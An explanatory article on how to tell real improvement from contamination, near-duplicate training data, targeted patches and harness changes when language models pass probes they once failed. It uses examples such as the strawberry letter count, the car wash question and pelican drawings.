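# Telling real improvement from contamination and patching when language models pass tests they once failed

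## What it means for a gap to close, and the ways a score can rise

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure what models can do, and they usually report the percentage of correct answers. A probe is a narrower test built to expose one particular weakness. Its designers suspect that a model lacks an ability it appears to have, so they write questions that should be easy for any system with that ability.

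Newer models often score far better on a probe than the models first tested on it. A higher score may mean that the weakness is gone, but it may also result from the probe's publication, which lets later models learn from the questions and shows developers what to repair. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how developers train a model.

### The stages of training, and where a test gets in

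Most companies disclose little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model works through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages and documents, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make each actual next token a little more probable. In the next, shorter stage, the model trains on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The team deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning in this data.

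The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on much smaller and more selective data. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose result a program can verify, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This stage produces much of the skill of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

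A published probe can enter at any of these stages. The paper that introduces it prints sample questions, its authors post the full set in a code repository, and people discuss the answers on forums. Web crawlers collect all three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Developers filter for known tests, but removing exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, synthetic variants, and samples distilled from another model's output (Song, Yan and colleagues, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026).

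Testing a model can itself put benchmark questions into training data. When researchers try a benchmark on a chatbot, they type the questions into the chat window, often with helpful instructions, and the company may later train on those conversations. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this indirect data leaking. Published records of test runs carry the same risk, so Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, puts a CAPTCHA in front of its logs to keep bots out.

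A newer way for scores to rise is through purchased training tasks. Laboratories buy reinforcement learning environments, which are packaged tasks with automatic checking, and a supplier who knows which tests matter has a strong incentive to build tasks that resemble them. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

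Some developers check both the data they buy and their own data for overlap with tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Other developers cannot be sure there is no overlap. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts of June 2026, the month the model's training data ends, and acknowledged that it had not verified whether the problems overlap with that data. Detecting overlap requires a measurement from outside the training run. When training data overlap with a test, the training error falls and the test score rises, just as they would if the model were getting better (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026).

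### Gaps, and five reasons for a higher score

A gap is the difference between two scores that would be equal if the model had the ability being tested. Suppose a probe has 100 pairs of questions about companies. One question in each pair asks who founded a given company, and the other names the founder and asks for the company. A model answers 90 of the first kind correctly and 30 of the second, so the gap is 60 points. A later model answers 92 and 80, so the gap has closed to 12 points. Closing refers only to this change in scores, so a gap can also close because the model gets worse at the easier question. Usually the lower score rises, and there are five ordinary explanations for that.

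The model may have memorised the questions. This is the plainest form of contamination, in which the training data included test items or equivalent material. *LeakScale* (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment, using four-option questions on which the untrained models did no better than guessing. It exposed models to some items and withheld comparable ones. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on the exposed items across two model families and two subject areas.

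The model may also have trained on the same kind of question without having seen the actual ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define soft contamination as training on semantic duplicates, which are examples worded differently from a test question but solved by the same reasoning. Their search of Olmo 3's training data suggests that soft contamination is common. They call the resulting gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen questions from the same test but not to related tests.

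Third, a score can rise through a targeted fix, where the developer knows of the probe and changes the training, prompts or tools to pass it. The change can be very small. On FrontierCode, a programming test that penalises edits outside the requested task, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was losing marks for small unrequested additions. Adding one instruction to be brief reduced these additions. Anthropic reported its scores without that instruction, but a less scrupulous developer could have kept it and reported a higher score for the same model.

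A score can rise without any change in the model. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites wrong answer keys for 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.5% of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in the physics test CritPt before using it. Correcting a faulty question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and so can a change in the harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, memory and tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how safety filters intercepted some test questions when evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In one harness, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered in Fable's place. Through the ordinary programming interface, the evaluator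 got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure. The later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, yet Anthropic reports 55.8% for one and 60.9% for the other on the same set of terminal tasks.

The remaining explanation is that the ability improved, so the model now does what the probe was meant to sample, even on questions that look nothing like the probe. The five explanations can occur together, but they predict different results when someone tests the models on more than the published questions. A fresh twin is a new question set made the same way as the published one and matched to it in difficulty. A control test is a different test of the same ability.

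| Explanation | Published questions | Fresh twin | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions memorised | Rises | Little or no change | No change |
| Trained on the same kind of question | Rises | Rises about as much | Usually little change |
| Targeted fix | Rises | Rises if the fix covers the question type, flat if it covers only known items | Usually flat |
| Test or harness faulty or changed | Rises, and so does the earlier model on a retest | Rises if it shares the correction or the new harness | Rises only if it shares the new harness |
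| Ability improved | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises |

Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately produced several of these patterns by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on half of a test and then testing it on both halves. Training on exact copies of questions from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half the model had seen and by 2.4 on the other half, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about stories, raised scores on both halves by about 20 points but did not change the score on a separate test of detective stories. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised scores on both halves and on a different programming test, which went from 55.3% to 67.0%. The table includes the word "usually" because training on one kind of question sometimes improves performance on other kinds too.

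### Measuring the excess

The basic comparison sets the gain on the published questions against the gain on the twin:

excess gain = (later − earlier score on the published set) − (later − earlier score on the fresh twin)

In an invented example, the earlier model scores 40 on both the published set and its twin, a set of new questions of the same type. The later model scores 90 on the published set and 65 on the twin. The gains are 50 and 25 points, so the excess is 25 points. This means half of the apparent improvement does not carry over to new questions. The 25 points that do carry over still need to be explained.

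Why bother with the earlier model at all, when the later one's 90 and 65 already differ? Because the twin might simply be harder. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, warn that a slightly harder comparison set would make an innocent model look inflated. Subtracting the earlier scores removes a constant difference in difficulty. Their own method is more elaborate and allows for a difference that varies with the level of the score. They run a group of reference models on both sets, plot one score against the other, and read off what a model with a given score on the comparison set should get on the original. In their illustration a model with 60% on the comparison set ought to get 37% on the original and in fact gets 72%, so they attribute 35 points to contamination. (They use that word for the inflated score itself, whatever caused it.)

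Sampling error is larger here than people tend to expect because the excess combines four scores. If the two invented sets had 100 questions each, the standard error of the excess would be about 9 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 7 to 43. With 1,000 questions each, it would run from about 19 to 31. These figures treat the four scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so a paired analysis can usually reduce the error somewhat. People who keep questions secret often keep only a few, which makes the scores noisier. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes this effect in its simulation of the benchmark business. Repeating the same few questions reduces the error less than one might hope. Anthropic ran at least 700 trials per model on 70 scientific tasks and still had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, because each model solved most tasks either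 nearly always or hardly ever.

Ceilings also distort the comparison. Suppose the earlier model had already memorised part of the published set and scored 90 there and 60 on the twin, while the later model scores 98 and 85. The gains are 8 and 25, so the excess is minus 17, even though the later model's published score is still 13 points too high. Once scores reach the maximum, the published set cannot show any further gain, genuine or otherwise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that on such a test most of the remaining information lies in the few questions that are still hard and that models have not yet seen. Comparing the models on those questions is better than comparing their total scores, though having fewer questions makes the results noisier.

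### When the excess is zero

The invented example can be extended with a control test, a different test of the same ability, on which the score rises only from 40 to 45. The score on the twin rose by 25 points, so most of what carried over to new questions seems to depend on the form of the question. If the twin had also gone from 40 to 90, the excess would be zero, and memorisation of the published items would be an unlikely explanation. But a model that had trained on thousands of questions made by the same recipe would produce exactly these figures, since the twin comes from that recipe too. Only the control test, still at 45, would give any sign of that training.

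Zero excess does occur. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private halves, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on both, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public half. This is good evidence against leaked questions, but it doesn't rule out that developers had trained on questions of the same type.

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) show in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* how much a score can rise when a model trains on examples made with the test's own recipe. The test, MathNet-Retrieve, asks a search model to find a reworded version of a mathematics problem among 117,088 documents. The test's makers had a language model write the reworded versions from one fixed prompt, which they published. Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of the same search model on 6,145 examples each. The first copy's examples came from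 the published prompt, run through a different company's language model. The second copy's examples came from a computer algebra system, which altered formulas and checked that the problems stayed equivalent. On the easiest tier, the first copy found the right document 62.4% of the time and the second 17.1%. Leaked test items accounted for about one point of that 45-point difference.

The next test used real duplicates, olympiad problems printed in two languages, which no language model had written. The lead shrank from 45 points to under 10, and both trained copies did worse than the untrained original, which scored 84.7%. Some of that loss may come from training only in English. But on reprints within a single language, the copy trained on the recipe had no measurable lead. A fresh twin made with the published prompt would presumably have missed this entirely, because leaked items contributed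 so little to the lead.

A flat score on a control test can also mislead when the model scores near chance. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a control, where guessing gives about 24%, so it might have improved a good deal without its score rising. They recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

### Is training on the recipe a fault?

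People disagree about whether training a model on the kinds of task in a test is legitimate, and both sides have a case. People learn to multiply large numbers by practising, and nobody calls that cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, hold that using knowledge of a test's tasks in training is "not a malpractice" and is probably unavoidable anyway. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a stronger version as an objection to their own argument. Developers could add every common task to the training data, and a model's performance on other tasks would then hardly matter in practice.

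*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) takes an older, stricter view. It counts a model as contaminated if its training exposed it to the test's type of question, even if the developer intended this, because the score no longer supports a claim about what the model does with few examples. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish competence at exams from the ability to handle really new tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues see some merit in the objection, but they reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer separate training from testing, and that a model that interpolates perfectly between familiar examples may still be unable to handle unfamiliar ones.

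Even those who accept training on task material find that it distorts comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same pretraining compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned every model on the same task material, the lead fell to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. The newer models really had been better at those questions, but a modest amount of fine-tuning made the older ones about as good.

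Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what someone is claiming. If the claim is that a model can now multiply, training on multiplication is a perfectly good way to get there, and new multiplication problems will show whether the claim is true. But most probes use multiplication, or facts about founders, as a convenient sample of something more general, such as whether a model can apply what it knows when a question takes an unfamiliar form. Training on the sample can raise the score to 100, but neither that score nor one on new questions generated the same way would show whether the general ability has improved.

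## Counting letters and driving to the car wash: questions that went viral

The simplest test is a single question. In August 2024 people began posting screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected some of the posts, along with press stories from the same week. In one exchange, ChatGPT still answered two after the user spelled out the word and counted three r's. OpenAI had a project internally named Strawberry at the time, which helped the joke spread.

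### Why letters are hard to count

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters, because a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. No list of whole words could cover everything people write, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so an algorithm builds the vocabulary from chunks that occur often. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains two r's, so the model has to learn the spelling from text that happens to reveal it. It has to do this for many different tokens, because a capital letter or a bracket in front changes how the word is split. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list variants of the word that use 22 different tokens between them.

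Researchers tested whether tokens make letters hard to count by training two copies of a small model on the same data in the same order, with the spelling of each token built into one copy's input. That copy answered 27.4% of letter-counting questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary one. Tokens therefore account for part of the difficulty, but the copy given the spelling still failed on most words, so it evidently has trouble with the counting too.

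Larger models do learn to spell, but unevenly. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on character-level tasks. One task asked for the length of a word, which requires the same access to letters as the strawberry question. With thinking (written intermediate reasoning) switched off, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. With thinking on, for a somewhat different mix of models, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so length must explain some of the drop in accuracy. But random strings of the same lengths, which tokenisers cut into smaller pieces, were usually no harder and sometimes easier.

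A model can count letters correctly in one word and incorrectly in a similar one without anyone having deliberately caused the difference. In August 2024, a Language Log reader noticed that a chatbot miscounted the letters in "strawberry" but counted correctly in "raspberry" and "loganberry".

### The announcement of April 2026

By November 2025 the leading models answered the usual strawberry question correctly. Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants, such as misspellings and invented words, that still produced errors. They published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the question itself. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that "at long last" it could count the r's in "strawberry". The post also announced success on a newer viral question about driving to a car wash.

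Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's. One posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one r. A journalist tried both words on GPT-5.5 for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026) and got three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". The article suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for specific cases.

Changing one word is a quick way to look for a patch. It is a fresh twin with only one question. But success on the famous word and failure on a similar one can come from a partial skill as easily as from a targeted fix. If a model counts correctly in 90% of words, ten people who each try a different word have a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and the mistake is what they post. The loganberry comment shows the reverse, with the famous word wrong and similar words right, at a time when there was no fix to suspect.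 The two wrong counts for "cranberry" also differed from each other, which suggests chance or different settings.

A convincing check would use perhaps 200 words matched to "strawberry" in length, tokens and repeated letters. It would ask fixed versions of both the current and previous models to count letters in each word many times, with thinking on and off. If "strawberry" went from mostly wrong to always right while accuracy on the matched words stayed the same, a targeted fix would be hard to deny. If accuracy rose similarly on all the words, the model would have improved at counting letters, whether through special training or not. The screenshots from both sides of the April exchange fall far short of this test.

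### Walk or drive?

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026. The poster wanted to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Four chat assistants all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later Opper, a company that offers many models through one gateway, published a systematic trial, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich gave each model the question alone and a forced choice between driving and walking. Eleven of the 53 chose to drive. He then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, two Gemini 3 models and the much smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 chose to drive in seven of the ten runs, and 33 models never did. One of those 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had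 been among the original eleven. Its first answer was right only by accident, since it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive.

Opper also had the polling firm Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Some of the others surely clicked without thinking, but some may have read the question differently. Nobody with a dirty car in the driveway needs advice on this, so a cooperative listener may suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the question is whether such a short drive is worthwhile. Respondents had only two buttons and could not ask which was meant. This kind of ambiguity, also a problem in school mathematics tests, makes 71.5% a poor measure of human reasoning. It also means that a model could start answering "drive" merely because its training taught it to treat odd questions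 as riddles.

In April, TechRadar's journalist found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended walking. Gemini and Grok both answered that the car had to come too, and Grok added that the question had become "a popular test". Discussion of the question must therefore have reached Grok through training data or a web search. Grok may not have needed that discussion to answer correctly, though, because Grok-4 had passed all ten of Wunderlich's runs within days of the original post, too soon for any training aimed at the question.

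Public discussion may still have helped other models. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says the example no longer works because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." Her colleague Chris Hay says instead that the failures come mostly from small models or from models with thinking switched off.

Hay's explanation fits the best record of the consumer apps. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) logged 89 runs of a similar question between March and May. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed in identical words with thinking off, and all but 5.4 passed with thinking on. TechRadar names the model it tried but not the mode, so OpenAI's announcement and the journalist's report of a failure could both have been true of GPT-5.5 on the same day.

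The surrounding instructions matter as much. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers in 20 tries when it received only the question, and 85% correct answers when it was also told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with this instruction alone, but only zero and six times out of 20 when the instruction was placed inside two long prompts of the kind that commercial products use. A company could therefore fix a viral failure without changing the model, and an unrelated change to its prompt could bring the failure back.

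Horrocks also found that DeepSeek R1 failed the car wash question in April but passed in May, after an update. In April, its written reasoning reached the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to walking. Horrocks declines to say whether DeepSeek had the question in mind when it updated the model, and with one run per setting, even the improvement is uncertain. A model that answers "drive" seven times out of ten, as GPT-5 did in Wunderlich's test, will fail one try and pass the next 21% of the time without any change to the model.

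### Taking away the reason to drive

More runs would deal with chance, but not with a model that has simply come to favour driving. Li and colleagues get at this by changing the errand. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the right answer is to walk. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, for instance by turning a couch into a lamp, and kept only those on which at least four of five human raters agreed. This also removes most of the ambiguity. Their score is

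selectivity = share choosing the demanding option when it is needed − share choosing it when it is not

where the demanding option is driving, in the car wash case. A model that always says "drive" scores zero. The human raters scored 0.87.

The July 2026 versions of ten models scored between 0.41 and 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time it was needed, but also in 18% of the cases where it was not, so its perfect record on ordinary car-wash-style questions overstates its ability. All ten models chose the demanding option unnecessarily more often than they missed it when it was needed. They still did worst on the questions most like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

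One model in a separate experiment shows why the pairs are needed. Li and colleagues read off the probabilities that GPT-OSS-120B assigned to "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, and its answers shifted with distance in much the same way for both errands. A check that changed only the distance would have passed it. (In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give their reasoning, the same model chose to drive once in ten runs.)

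*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 new requests, each with an impossible step hidden among numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The set is harder than the original car wash question by design, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had failed and reworded the ones it got right. The scores show that the weakness was still easy to provoke in 2026, but they cannot show that a model which passes the original question has been patched.

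Neither study includes the models of November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether those models still have the wider weakness.

### A pelican on a bicycle

The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", a test that has lasted longer than most. SVG is a format that describes a picture as written instructions for shapes, so a model that only produces text can draw in it. In Willison (2025), *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, he called even the best results "laughably awful" and said he was not worried about cheating because, if a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, he would try other creatures on other vehicles. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimises for such drawings.

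In April 2026 a small Qwen model drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, so Willison used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. He concluded that Qwen was not cheating. A Hacker News commenter, Topfi, replied with the same model's drawing of a sloth on a skateboard, which was barely recognisable as anything. As with "cranberry", the result of a single similar prompt can be evidence for or against cheating, depending on which prompt is chosen.

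In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran the check on a larger scale. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, for a total of 1,008 pictures, and another model graded them from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Castillo then estimated how much better each company's model did on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together than the difficulty of the drawing would predict. One of the 21 estimates passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce.

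That is fair evidence against a crude fix by any one company, but weaker evidence against a small fix, because the margins of error average about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The method also compares each company with the average of all seven, so it would miss a boost that they all shared. The pelican's low rank makes a large shared boost unlikely.

The grid also cannot reveal training on animals and vehicles in general, as Castillo acknowledges. Google seems to have done this kind of broader training. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, its Gemini lead Jeff Dean posted a video with the pelican, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates, as Willison reported. Once a developer works on drawings of this kind in general, swapping the animal no longer reveals that work. The drawings do get better, however, which helps users who want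 a giraffe in a car. By November 2026 Willison (2026) was describing GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing as "Good bicycle, good pelican". Because Gemini's pelicans had been great for a while, he also gave Gemini 4 a newer task, an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

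## Near-copies of test questions in training data

Outsiders cannot check whether Google or OpenAI trained a model on drawings of pelicans or questions about car washes. Olmo 3's training data are public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search them for near-copies of test questions. They searched for programming exercises from MBPP, programming-contest problems from CodeForces, 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, and 1,000 logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogic. Other researchers use the logic-grid puzzles to test whether models can combine many small steps.

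### The search and what it found

The search covered 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, about 260 gigabytes of text. Matching words would have found copies but not rewordings, so the team used an embedding model. This converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

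similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two passages point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the passages are unrelated. For each MBPP and CodeForces question, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets and picked 100 of them. A Gemini model judged whether each passage set the same task as the question, or a larger task that included it. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first model had accepted, and the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first model's errors.

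Duplicates can have hardly a phrase in common. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. For 10010001 the answer is 4, from the stretch 001000. The matching training example gives a list of integers and asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbours. If you replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, the exercise becomes a case of the training example, and the same short loop solves both. Duplicates can also be in different languages. An exercise on reversing the vowels in a word matched a Java program, and one on sorting a dictionary matched a snippet with a comment in Chinese.

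Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The search found none for MuSR. It would be hard to collect a large amount of code without including beginners' exercises like those in MBPP, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, so the MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems.

The CodeForces figure is more surprising but less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the first judge missed many true duplicates, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. That judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. But each problem had up to 500 candidates, and the judges confirmed only 1,150 pairs for 468 problems, or roughly one candidate in 200. When true duplicates are this rare, even a few wrong acceptances per thousand candidates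 could add many problems to the count. The stronger model's recheck should have removed most of these mistakes, but the figure depends heavily on that recheck.

It also depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. Only a quarter of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were verbatim restatements or plain paraphrases. In 63% of the pairs, the problems looked different but shared an algorithm. A programmer who has seen an algorithm before has learned something useful, so these pairs alone don't show that anything is wrong with the scores.

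The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, including solutions. The Allen Institute had reported that the model scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before that stage and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though nobody has trained the model without them to check. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Other developers may have made the same mistake, but outsiders could find this one only because the data were open.

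### Why filters miss near-copies

Developers' filters mostly look for shared text. A typical filter flags a training example that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the filters described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 and ran them, along with some standard methods, on the duplicates they had found. GPT-4's filter, which searches for a shared run of 50 characters, was the most effective, removing 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may somewhat understate what the filters catch, because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data and probably removed the easiest copies to detect. Still, none of these methods could have detected the binary-string exercise.

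Spiesberger and colleagues also looked up the published filtering methods of nine model releases. Only the description for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check on meaning, and it gives no details. Text matching was still in use in late 2026, although the team described earlier compared its terminal tasks with test items for similar meaning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and drops any training sample that contains at least half of them. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a model for formal proofs, reports 29 overlaps among 2,137 test problems. For problems in ordinary language, its filter required the complete statement to match exactly. A thoroughly reworded test question would get past either filter.

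A filter based on similarity alone would not work well either. Even above a similarity of 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates, and many true duplicates scored lower. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a small model trained to recognise duplicates. As a first step they built two, which found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates in held-out pairs. But a developer who deleted everything such a model finds would lose a good deal of ordinary programming material, such as every passage that teaches someone to pick out even numbers.

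### Training on half of a test

The half-test experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured how near-copies affect scores, since finding near-copies does not show that they raise scores. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for Olmo 3 to imitate. The controls were detective stories for MuSR, school science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, for MBPP. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

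| Test | Training material | Before | After, copied half | After, other half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same facts, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, reordered, new categories | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
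| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | New versions in Python | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

MuSR gives the clearest result. Its makers generated each mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, such as their motives and opportunities, and had a language model write the story. Some near-copies were new stories written from the same tree, and others also changed facts that did not affect the answer. Training on any version raised the score to between 86% and 88% on both halves of the test. Even exact copies helped as much with new mysteries as with the ones in the training data, so the model cannot simply have memorised the stories and must have learned how to handle mysteries generated this way.

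The teacher model contributed to the gain. In a shorter run on exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with worked answers from Opus 4.5 but 82.5% with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The teachers themselves scored 91.6% and 84.0%, so Olmo 3 scored slightly below its teacher both times. Training on passages that only resembled the mysteries barely helped, with a best score of 68.6%. The control stayed flat, but that is weak evidence because its scores were close to chance.

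The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret. Exact copies raised scores on both halves, reworded puzzles made no clear difference, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by nearly nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changes moved the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the originals. About half of the test, including many of the supposedly unseen puzzles, was already in Olmo 3's data. The science questions were also a poor control for logic. The results show little more than that near-copies do not always help.

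On MBPP, the control half improved by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2 points on the other half. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller gain could be chance, but the larger probably isn't. It may come from the training material, for which Opus 4.5 wrote new solutions with a comment above nearly every line. Training on annotated Python code would improve the model's programming in general, which makes MBPP a poor example of shallow generalization.

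### A realistic dose

Those experiments trained the model on nothing but test material, which no developer would do by accident. To estimate a natural dose, Spiesberger and colleagues used the share of true duplicates among the closest 0.1% of passages, which was 40% for MBPP:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

The rate is 4 duplicates of a given question per 10,000 training examples. The researchers applied it to MuSR because Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had no duplicates of that test, so the experiment would contain only the ones they added. Starting from 10,000 ordinary examples, they replaced 500 with near-copies, four for each of 125 mysteries. A second run used exact copies instead, and a third kept the ordinary examples. The table shows scores on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

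| Base model | Before | Ordinary data | With near-copies | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training with near-copies put all three models 10 to 11 points ahead of the ordinary run on mysteries they had not seen. For Olmo 3, about half of that lead appeared because the ordinary run got worse. It scored 57.4% after five passes, slightly better than the run with near-copies, then fell to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give. The Qwen results are more reliable because the ordinary runs finished above where they started, and the runs with near-copies already had a statistically significant lead after five passes.

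The experiment is best read as showing what happens to a test as widely imitated as MBPP, because its rate of duplicates comes from MBPP. Exercises like MBPP's are very common, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The rate is four in 10,000 training examples for each question, which adds up to 5% of all the examples across the 125 questions. A published probe could approach that level if developers or their suppliers produced practice questions like the probe's, but nothing here measures how often they do.

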